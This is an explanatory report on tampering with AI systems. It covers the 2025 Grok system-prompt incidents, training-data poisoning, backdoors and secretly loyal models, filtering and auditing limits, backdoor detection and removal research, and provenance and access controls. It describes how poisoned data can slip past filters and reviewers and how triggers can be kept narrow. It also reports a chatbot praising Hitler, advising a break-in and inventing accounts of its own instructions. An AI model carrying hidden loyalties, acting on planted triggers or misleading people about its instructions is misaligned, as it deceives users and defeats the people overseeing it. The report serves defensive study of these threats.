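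Sabotage by an aggrieved employee is the most probable threat, since it has already happened, but the known damage was mostly lost time and computing power. States have more skill and stronger reasons to tamper, and they have attacked industrial systems before. But Banerjee and Aarne think states had little reason to sabotage AI while it wasn't central to weapons or infrastructure, and stealing a model benefits a state more immediately than corrupting one. State tampering should become more likely as armies and governments depend more on AI.

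Secret tampering by an executive is probably rarer because there are few executives, but the usual controls are least likely to stop it. The probability that an AI agent will tamper with training is the hardest to estimate. It may be low for any one task, but agents now perform so many tasks that even rare tampering could matter.

An insider can change what a chatbot tells millions of people by editing its system prompt, without needing access to the training data or weights. In 2025, changes to the system prompt of xAI's Grok had this effect.

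## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed without proper review in 2025?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone on Musk's social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so a large audience quickly sees the effects of a bad change to its system prompt. This happened three times in 2025.

The three episodes involved different failures of approval. Suppose someone adds a line about turnips to the cooking assistant's system prompt. If they had no permission to do so, or bypassed a required check, the change is unauthorized. If they were allowed to edit the prompt but nobody else looked at the line, the change is authorized but unreviewed. If colleagues approved the line because they shared the editor's preference for turnips, they reviewed the change but judged it badly. Tighter access controls help only against unauthorized changes, and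 a second approver doesn't help if that person has poor judgment.

### February: sources to ignore

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. One line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had previously named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation.

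Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He described the employee as a recent arrival from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. xAI didn't say when the employee added the line, but Grok 3 had been public for only about a week.

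By this account, a single employee could change what Grok told the public. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the edit before a larger update went live. If so, xAI had a review process that failed to catch the edit. The employee seems to have had ordinary access to the prompt, so the change was probably authorized but either not reviewed or reviewed carelessly.

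Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. Users caught the problem, but they had to extract the prompt from Grok themselves. The prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep it out of ordinary answers.

### May: an answer to every question

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, it answered questions about baseball salaries and HBO's name changes by bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got such a reply to a photo from a dog show. She told Newsday (2025) that the replies made nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the topic in a way that made it come up far more often than intended.

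Users and reporters spotted the behavior within hours, and xAI stopped it the same day. Someone also deleted many of the replies. xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full, came late on May 15, nearly two days after the edit. xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

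xAI did not say who made the edit, why, how they got around the review or what the edit said. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't say what happened to the people involved either. Newsday attributes the edit to an employee, but xAI's statement doesn't identify the person as one. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspected Musk, who had shared a misleading post about murdered white farmers the day before, but acknowledged having no proof.

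Grok told reporters that xAI had directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, according to *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). But it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. Chatbots can invent plausible accounts of their own instructions, so neither answer is good evidence of what its instructions were.

xAI said the May edit was unauthorized, but its statement is the only evidence for this, and nobody outside the company can rule out that a senior person ordered the edit. xAI promised afterward that "employees" would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review, but did not say whether that included Musk.

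On May 15, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. A July letter from 16 members of Congress, published as Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), treats xAI's statement about the unauthorized edit as the company's explanation for this answer too. But the statement doesn't mention the Holocaust, and Grok gave the answer after xAI had fixed the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests the answer may have been a side effect of the edit. Another possible cause is the ordinary prompt, which xAI published that week and which instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

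### July: two changes in two days

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that by July 6, xAI had completely rewritten the prompt it published on GitHub. xAI added instructions that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and that it should assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

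At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before a request reaches the model. The update added a set of retired instructions to what the model received. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota. xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. That evening it removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt.

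xAI apologized late on July 11. In the statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI said that its staff had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior changed. They traced the problem to three of the old lines. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together these made Grok continue whatever a thread had started, including hate speech.

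The timing supports this explanation. The "politically incorrect" line had been public since July 6, but the most extreme posts began only after the code update. However, both sets of instructions were active on July 8, and xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, so the two may have caused the posts in combination. xAI also never explained why it removed the published line if the old instructions were the cause.

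xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model, and that no other service using Grok was affected. But the model may have contributed. On July 10, before xAI's statement, Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, had guessed that the published lines were the cause. The programmer Ian Bicking objected to this guess that a change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. The same objection applies to the old instructions, which may have set off the behavior in a model whose safety training was too weak to resist them.

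In August, xAI told lawmakers that the posts came from an "unintended update" and were "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. That is a plausible description of the code change, but it doesn't fit the July 6 rewrite, which followed Musk's public promise to change Grok's answers.

xAI hasn't said who approved the code update or whether a reviewer knew it would bring back old instructions. A reviewer can read every changed line of code without seeing the text that the running system will put together. xAI's tests might have caught the problem, but only if they covered the complete instructions as the model received them.

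| Change | How long it was live | Who noticed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump | Unknown, probably about a week at most | Users who read the prompt | Authorized but unreviewed, or missed in review |
| May: give a set response on a political topic | Several hours | Users who got irrelevant replies, then reporters | Unauthorized, according to xAI |
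| July: published rewrite | The "politically incorrect" line, about two days | Users who read the prompt | Almost certainly authorized and badly judged; review unknown |
| July: old instructions added by code | 16 hours | Users and xAI staff | Apparently an accident in an authorized update; review unknown |

### Did the promised remedies work?

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The July episode came less than eight weeks later.

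Publishing the prompts helped outsiders find the July 6 rewrite. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about it on the morning of July 8, about seven hours before xAI disabled the bot. But nobody could object to the old instructions in advance, because the code added them without any change to the published prompt. Some of the old text, including the passage about being "extremely skeptical", had appeared on GitHub in May, though Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared there.

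Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates might still have missed the July problem if they copied only the prompt file. A reliable public record would have to show the final instructions the model receives after all the code has run.

It is unclear what the additional checks were. If they applied only to edits of the prompt file, a code update that added instructions from elsewhere would have bypassed them. The lawmakers asked xAI in their letter which checks it had introduced since May. In its July statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI described testing before release and said it had now added further release procedures and monitoring tools, but gave no details of the additions.

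Monitoring was too slow. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. Even if that was just before noon, the bot stayed on for more than three hours afterward. According to the lawmakers' letter, the bot repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in a single hour. xAI said it monitored the bot through technical staff and user feedback, but its statement doesn't mention the round-the-clock team, so it's unclear whether that team was working by then.

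xAI handled the next problems better. When asked "What do you think?", the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions so that it could match them. On July 15, xAI said that it had changed the prompts to prevent this and published the new wording. Anyone could now read the added rule that answers must come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

The published prompts also let outsiders test past changes. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under different historical prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). Such a test can't reproduce instructions that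 xAI never published, but it gives better evidence than screenshots of single answers.

Review can't prevent a change that the person in charge wants. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WUSF (2025). Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favorite concern of Musk's. The change was authorized and Musk announced it openly, so it didn't violate the pipeline's integrity as defined at the start. People can still object that it made Grok less truthful.

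### Are the prompts still public in 2026?

In November 2025, xAI was more open about its system prompts than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published prompts for several Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps but left out the descriptions of the tools the model could use.

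The repository is still public, but xAI appears to have stopped maintaining it. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on November 18, 2025. xAI has since announced Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, according to the release list in its *Grok Voice 3.0*. Readers can therefore inspect old prompts but cannot tell from the repository what prompts the current models receive. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

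xAI has made one partial exception. In July 2026, it released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the main system prompt, as Willison reported. That doesn't replace the promise from May 2025, which was to let the public review every change to Grok's prompts.

Another public record at xAI has deteriorated. Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, launched in October 2025 with logs of suggested edits and a live feed of changes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the feed had disappeared by early March and that decisions on edits had stopped in late April without an announcement. They also found that many edits once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected, even though some of the changes were still in the articles. The relabeling probably resulted from a mass rewrite in March, not an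 attempt to deceive, but outsiders discovered it only because researchers had saved an earlier copy of the log. A company can change or abandon a log that it controls, so publishing the log doesn't by itself make it trustworthy.

### The same lapse in training data

In all three episodes, the known changes were to Grok's instructions, and nobody has shown that anyone tampered with its weights. Instructions are easier to investigate than weights because staff can read them, remove a suspicious line and see the effect within minutes. This let xAI undo each known change within hours of discovering it.

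Suppose the employee in February had instead added a few dozen examples to Grok's fine-tuning data, each showing an assistant dismissing reports that Musk spreads misinformation. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with fewer than a hundred examples, so a few dozen might have had some effect. Users would have found no suspicious line in the prompt, and the changed behavior would have appeared with the next model, among many other changes. Deleting the examples then would not have repaired the model, so xAI would have had to retrain it from an earlier checkpoint or try to train the behavior away.

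Training at least gives a developer time to test a model before the public uses it. An edit as clumsy as the one in May would probably fail even a brief test, since any question about baseball could reveal it. But someone who trained the same political message into a model could confine it to conversations about South Africa, which would prevent the irrelevant replies that exposed the May edit.

An accident like the one in July could also happen in training. A program that assembles training data might pick up a folder of old examples that the team had stopped using. Engineers can test each suspicious line in a prompt by running the bot again without it. Testing training data this way would mean training a new model without each suspicious batch, which can take days and cost a lot of money.

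Publishing prompts reveals little about changes made outside the prompt. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had fine-tuned the model or otherwise adjusted its outputs. Different search results could also explain the new answers, and xAI did not give a cause. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls. But according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, xAI had still not released a system card, which describes a model's training data and tests, when Grok 4 came out in July.

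Removing a bad instruction also doesn't remove what the model wrote while following it. Grok's "MechaHitler" posts became a meme, and a week later xAI reported that Grok 4 had found the meme when a user asked the model for its surname. xAI fixed this by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The meme is still on the public web, where a crawler could collect it for training another model.

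## Can tampering be found in the data or in the finished model?

Poisoned training data is readable, but it may be scattered among billions of documents. In a finished model, its effects are spread across weights that nobody can read. A developer can examine both the data and the weights. A company that downloads a model usually gets only the weights, and most customers can only query the model.

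### What a very good filter achieves

A simple filter might remove gibberish by measuring how predictable a text is. It would miss the technical-sounding documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a terminal command, because they read like ordinary prose. A classifier trained on known poison can recognize similar material, and a language model can judge each document, though this takes more compute.

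Suppose a developer has ten billion documents, about as many as the Olmo team had after removing duplicates. The filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good ones. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to survive has to get this many into the collection:

250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

The filter also discards this many good documents:

10,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000

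The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, that 250 getting through is enough for the attack, and that the attacker can't test drafts against the filter. An insider who can test drafts might need only 250 in total. Because the result is an average, an attacker with 250,000 documents would fall short about half the time, and would need about 283,000 to succeed with 97.5 percent probability.

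Writing a quarter of a million documents would be a lot of work for one person, but the Pravda network published that many articles about every 25 days in 2024. In a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, Banerjee and Aarne find that the attacker would have to poison only about 0.0003 percent of the text. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through. The percentage makes the filter look weaker than it is, because the filter multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. That would stop many individuals, though probably not a government. A larger campaign also gives people more chances to notice it.

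Losing ten million good documents out of ten billion would hardly hurt the model if the losses were random, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that realistic filters have much higher false-alarm rates than that. False alarms may also concentrate in certain subjects. For example, a filter that looks for malicious commands might remove many articles about computer security, which a coding model needs.

False alarms also make it hard to discover an attack. In the example, the filter flags about 10.25 million documents, and only one in 41 is poisoned. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. A developer would probably delete them unread and never learn that someone had tried to poison the model.

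Ordinary quality filters fall far short of these figures. In the web-comment study by Graf and colleagues, such filters rejected pages with planted comments barely more often than pages with their original comments.

### Review by a language model

Reviewers are more likely to find poisoned examples in post-training data, because the datasets are smaller and the poisoned share is usually larger. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data used to train their secretly loyal models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

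| Poison rate | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A developer who saw any of these conversations would have had good reason to investigate. But the counts are very small, and they show only how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned. A random sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned ones, so the reviewer probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned ones.

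The reviewer also flagged two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2 percent. If it performed equally well on web text with one poisoned document in 100,000, only about one in 5,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. This kind of review is therefore much more useful for a purchased fine-tuning dataset than for a web crawl.

The poison in this test was also easy to recognize because it showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning or inductive backdoors, in which every document is harmless on its own. They also cite *Phantom Transfer* by Draganov and colleagues (2026), in which poisoned datasets got past even reviewers who knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

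### Tracing a behavior back to its examples

If a developer already knows that a model misbehaves, they can search for the examples that taught it to. This is called data attribution. One common approach uses the same approximation that explains why clean training can miss a backdoor. Training on one example changes the model's error on the bad behavior by about

−η × (g_behavior · g_example)

where η is the learning rate and the two g's are the directions in which the weights would move to make the bad behavior more likely and to learn the example. The examples with the largest products probably contributed most to the behavior. For the turnip-loving cooking assistant, an engineer would take an answer that wrongly recommends turnips and rank the recipe pages by this score. Ideally the lighthouse pages would come out on top.

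Attribution has to start from a bad answer, so it can't discover a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found. It also takes a lot of computation, because the engineer has to calculate a direction for every document, preferably at several checkpoints. If the behavior comes from a pattern across thousands of harmless pages, each page accounts for only a small part of it.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a developer could list the behaviors that would be catastrophic, such as writing insecure code, and search the data for examples that might teach them. They consider this more tractable than looking for every kind of poison, because the list may be short.

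### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Testers who can only question a model have to bring out the bad behavior themselves. Suppose they send it n ordinary prompts and nothing goes wrong. If a fraction f of such prompts would set off the backdoor, the chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a model answers all n test prompts well, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3/n of prompts like those in the test. For 10,000 test prompts, that is about 0.03 percent. This bound does not cover prompts with a trigger that the test never included.

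Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about four years. The trigger may also be longer, or a topic instead of a phrase.

Lamerton and Roger measured how much auditors have to know before questioning a model becomes useful. They used prepared prompts with five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, having it continue a text outside the chat format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well. They collected 30 answers per technique for each model and each level of auditor knowledge.

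None of the techniques revealed the loyalty when the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or when they knew the kind of situation that activates it. When they knew the politician's name instead, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers from the three main models, and two other techniques revealed it in up to 13 percent. Writing the beginning of the model's answer or notes for it never worked on those models.

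Finding nothing in thirty answers is weak evidence on its own, because the true rate could still be about 10 percent. But the overall result is much stronger, because the auditors found nothing with any technique on any model at the three lower levels of knowledge.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until they gave it both the politician's name and the activating situation. The loyalty then appeared in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But with the same instructions, the smallest *untouched* model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of conversations. Auditors therefore need a clean model for comparison, and should try other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger tried other names with the prepared prompts on the middle-sized model, 18 percent of answers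 favored the politician the model was loyal to, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four others.

In principle, auditors could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 situations and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 200,000 conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive and suggest starting with the most likely beneficiaries.

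### What better access adds

The prepared prompts drew on an earlier exercise reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. They asked four teams who knew nothing about this objective to investigate the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

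The successful teams searched the training data, tested the model's behavior and examined its internal features with sparse autoencoders. According to Lamerton and Roger, simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but it comes from four teams and one model. That model's objective also affected many ordinary conversations, so the teams could find odd behavior and then look for its cause. If the model had instead had a backdoor with a rare trigger, they would have had no odd behavior to start from. Lamerton and Roger didn't test any methods that use the weights, so it is unknown whether these would have exposed the narrow loyalty they studied.

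### The TrojAI program

TrojAI was the longest effort to find backdoors in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The program concentrated on finished models because many organizations buy or download them without seeing the training data. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on test models that the teams could not see beforehand. In 2022, IARPA extended the program to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors.

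Reese and colleagues describe two main detection methods in their final report. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had a collection of similar models for comparison. On large models, a backdoor changes too small a share of the weights to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backward from the bad behavior to the trigger. For a model that sorts pictures into categories, a detector can take each category c in turn and look for a small patch δ that makes

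(average error when pictures with the patch should count as c) + λ × (size of δ)

as low as possible, where λ sets how strongly the search favors small patches. Turning every picture into a "cat" normally takes a large patch. If a tiny one is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the test models grew, though it takes much more computing power than weight analysis.

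The traditional methods fail on large language models because a chat model has no short list of categories to check. The detector has to search for both the behavior the attacker wanted and the text that triggers it, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. TrojAI could start working on such models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, so most of its experience comes from other kinds of AI. The teams also had to do considerable extra work to adapt a detector from images to text.

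The accidental weaknesses the program found in untampered models come from shortcuts the models learned. If a classifier's training pictures always show cows on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

### Scanning language models

Microsoft researchers have since built a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes how it works. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized text, then searches that text for strings that draw unusual attention inside the model and make its output unusually predictable. The highest-scoring strings are the most likely triggers.

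This avoids a hopeless search through every possible phrase. But the scanner needs the model's files, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A loyal model that adapts its words to each conversation would be much harder to detect. The scanner may also miss backdoors added by editing a few neurons. As Pogorelec reported, that technique requires no retraining, so the model may not have memorized any poisoned text.

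Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a few general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, to find a direction in these numbers that separates good behavior from bad. A probe that measures activity along this direction could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probe can do this only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to clearing one before deployment. Lamerton and Roger note that it may not work on models trained to evade it.

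Detecting a backdoor this way also doesn't show how to turn it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction built from the same questions. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would already have solved most of the problem.

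*Ghost Hunt* also describes a case where comparing a model with its original doesn't help much. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered them to rarely refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals on purpose, so a comparison can't by itself show whether the same person also added a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

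A defender who can't find the trigger might still be able to remove the backdoor. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, March 2026) describes how to clean a model without knowing its trigger or having a clean copy. This method was one of three new ones covered in Antipov's report of November 8, 2026.

The researchers first found out where a backdoor is stored. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word. In a poisoned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the backdoor still worked after they undid the poisoned changes to the attention parts, but undoing the changes to the MLPs eliminated it. The MLPs held many redundant copies of the backdoor, so it survived until the researchers had undone the changes in at least twelve consecutive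 blocks. It even survived when they shuffled the changes between blocks.

To find the responsible parts, they make six copies of the suspicious model and plant a different known backdoor in each. Every copy has a twin that trains on the same clean data without the poison. Subtracting the twin's weights from the copy's gives Δᵢ, the change that poisoning caused in copy i. Each channel j, a small group of weights in an MLP, then gets a score:

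score(j) = average size of Δᵢ,ⱼ + λ × average agreement in direction between copies

The researchers reset the highest-scoring 3 percent of channels in the 7-billion-weight model and 8 percent in the 13-billion-weight model, then retrain each model briefly on about 200 clean examples. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five kinds of attack, apparently with one answer counted per prompt.

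| Planted behavior | Model size (weights) | Untreated | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted or hostile answers | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Slanted or hostile answers | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

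The method clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 examples, which had no effect. In the last row, though, the trigger still worked about a quarter of the time. The treated models kept most of their abilities, but in one test on the smaller model, poisoning had cut its math score from 23.0 to 13.6 percent, and the treatment raised it only to 17.6 percent.

Li and Kim attribute their success to a "backdoor signature" that different backdoors share, but their results only modestly support this idea. When they ranked channels only by the size of the change, ignoring agreement between copies, the attack success rate was 10.3 percent, slightly better than the 10.7 percent for the full score. Agreement mostly helped preserve the model's other abilities.

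Li and Kim could measure the success rate because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A company using this method on a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't check whether the method had worked or whether the model had a backdoor to begin with. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that TrojAI's removal methods reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is clean.

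The other two methods in Antipov's article come from October 2026. One finds and removes the directions through which a backdoor acts in a fine-tuning add-on, which cut attack success from nearly 100 percent to under 10 percent. The other steers the backdoor into a separate module during training, and the developer then switches that module off. In most tests, this cut attack success from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. Only someone who controls the training can use this second method, so it can't clean a downloaded model.

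Many researchers now work on removing backdoors from add-ons because people share so many of them. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, report building a patch for a suspicious add-on in under 20 seconds and weakening five kinds of backdoor with it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports removing backdoors on at least 99.9 percent of test prompts by cutting out the small circuit responsible, with almost no damage when the add-on covered several layers. But this precision depended on training the add-on in a way that keeps such circuits separate, which an attacker has no reason to do.

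An attack success rate of zero may not last, as with the sleeper agents retrained to talk like pirates. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from the weights of an add-on cut attack success to 0 percent in models with up to 7 billion weights. But when any of the competing methods that edit only the weights was used, the backdoor rebounded within one pass of further training.

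### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an audit can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the model behaves on the kinds of prompts tested; whether a specific suspicion is true | Triggers and beneficiaries that nobody thought of |
| Weights | Some fixed triggers; unusual internal activity while a trigger is present | Abstract triggers and flexible loyalties |
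| Weights and a trusted earlier copy | Whether anyone has changed the model since that copy | Backdoors already in the copy, or hidden among expected changes |
| Training data | Openly harmful examples, especially in small datasets | Harmful patterns in harmless-looking data; direct edits to the weights |
| Training data and weights | The likely source of a behavior that auditors have noticed | Backdoors that leave no recognizable sign in either |

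A customer who can only ask a model questions should not accept a clean test report as evidence that it has no backdoor. The report can support a narrower claim, for example that the model showed no preference between two named companies in 10,000 relevant conversations. A company that downloads a model can also scan it, but if the scan finds nothing, the company's confidence should still depend mostly on who made the model and how.

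The developer is best placed to find tampering because it can examine both the data and the weights. Outside auditors could do the same if the developer gave them both, but they would also need proof that the weights were trained on exactly that data. Otherwise, a dishonest insider could give them a clean dataset that omits the 300 planted pages about lighthouses.

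## Which provenance and access controls protect training assets?

Proving that a set of weights came from a particular dataset depends partly on tools that software companies have used for years. These tools record what a file contained, who vouched for it and who changed it. They work well for stored files, but training is much harder to check.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and logs

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that resists deliberate forgery. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. But an intruder who can replace a dataset may also be able to replace the hash the company recorded for it.

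A digital signature prevents this as long as the supplier's private key stays secret. The supplier uses that key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make a valid one.

A manifest is a list of files and their hashes, so a single signature can cover all of them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a manifest for a whole training run. It would list the versions of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate, the type of chip, the logs and the finished weights. The signature proves that the signer made these statements, but it doesn't prove that they are true. It would still be valid if the signer had trained on other data and left it off the list.

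An append-only log lets people add entries but not change old ones without detection. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Changing one record in the log changes its hash and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison. Sigstore, a public signing service, keeps a log of this kind. *model-signing 1.1.1* explains that users can check whether a model's signature appears in the log. A company that watches the log can also notice signatures in its name that it never made.

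### Following one dataset from supplier to training run

Suppose the cooking company buys 40,000 comparisons of suppers to train its assistant. The supplier lists a hash of every comparison in a signed manifest. The company checks the signature, saves the original data and removes spam and duplicates with a version of its filter that two employees have approved. It then signs its own manifest, which lists the hashes of the filter and the filtered data. The training program rejects any file whose hash isn't in that manifest.

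| Tampering | What catches it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the delivered file | Its hash doesn't match the supplier's signed manifest | The attacker has the supplier's private key |
| An employee changes one label from soup to turnips | The hash of that comparison doesn't match | The employee can also sign the company's manifest |
| An engineer makes the filter drop comparisons that turnips lost | The filter's hash doesn't match the approved version | A colleague approves the change without understanding it |
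| The supplier's raters chose turnips dishonestly | None of these checks | It always gets through |

If the company hashed only its data, it could easily miss the filter change. The original comparisons would still match their hash, and the filtered ones would get a new, valid hash even though the filter had selected the wrong comparisons. The company can catch the change by also recording the filter's hash, or by rerunning the approved filter on the original data and comparing the results.

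Labels that were bad on arrival have a valid signature, matching hashes and a complete history. To find them, the company has to examine the labels themselves, for instance by having its own raters judge a random sample again. This takes a lot of work because honest people disagree about supper. If two honest raters disagree on 25 percent of pairs, flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the disagreement to

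0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 27.5 percent.

The company would have to relabel about 2,400 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small increase. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, flipping about 5 percent of labels was enough to plant a backdoor.

### Limiting who can make changes

Access controls are meant to prevent changes that hashes can only reveal afterward. The basic rule is least privilege, which limits the damage from a stolen password by giving each person and program only the access their work requires. For example, a data supplier can upload new files but can't change old ones, and the training program can read approved data but can't write to it.

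Separation of duties divides a process among several people so that, for example, the engineer who writes a filter doesn't hold the key that signs the company's manifest. Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve the same change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changing datasets and filters and for putting a new model into use. The rule has to cover every route into the running model. A check on Grok's prompt file alone would not have caught the code update that xAI made in July 2025.

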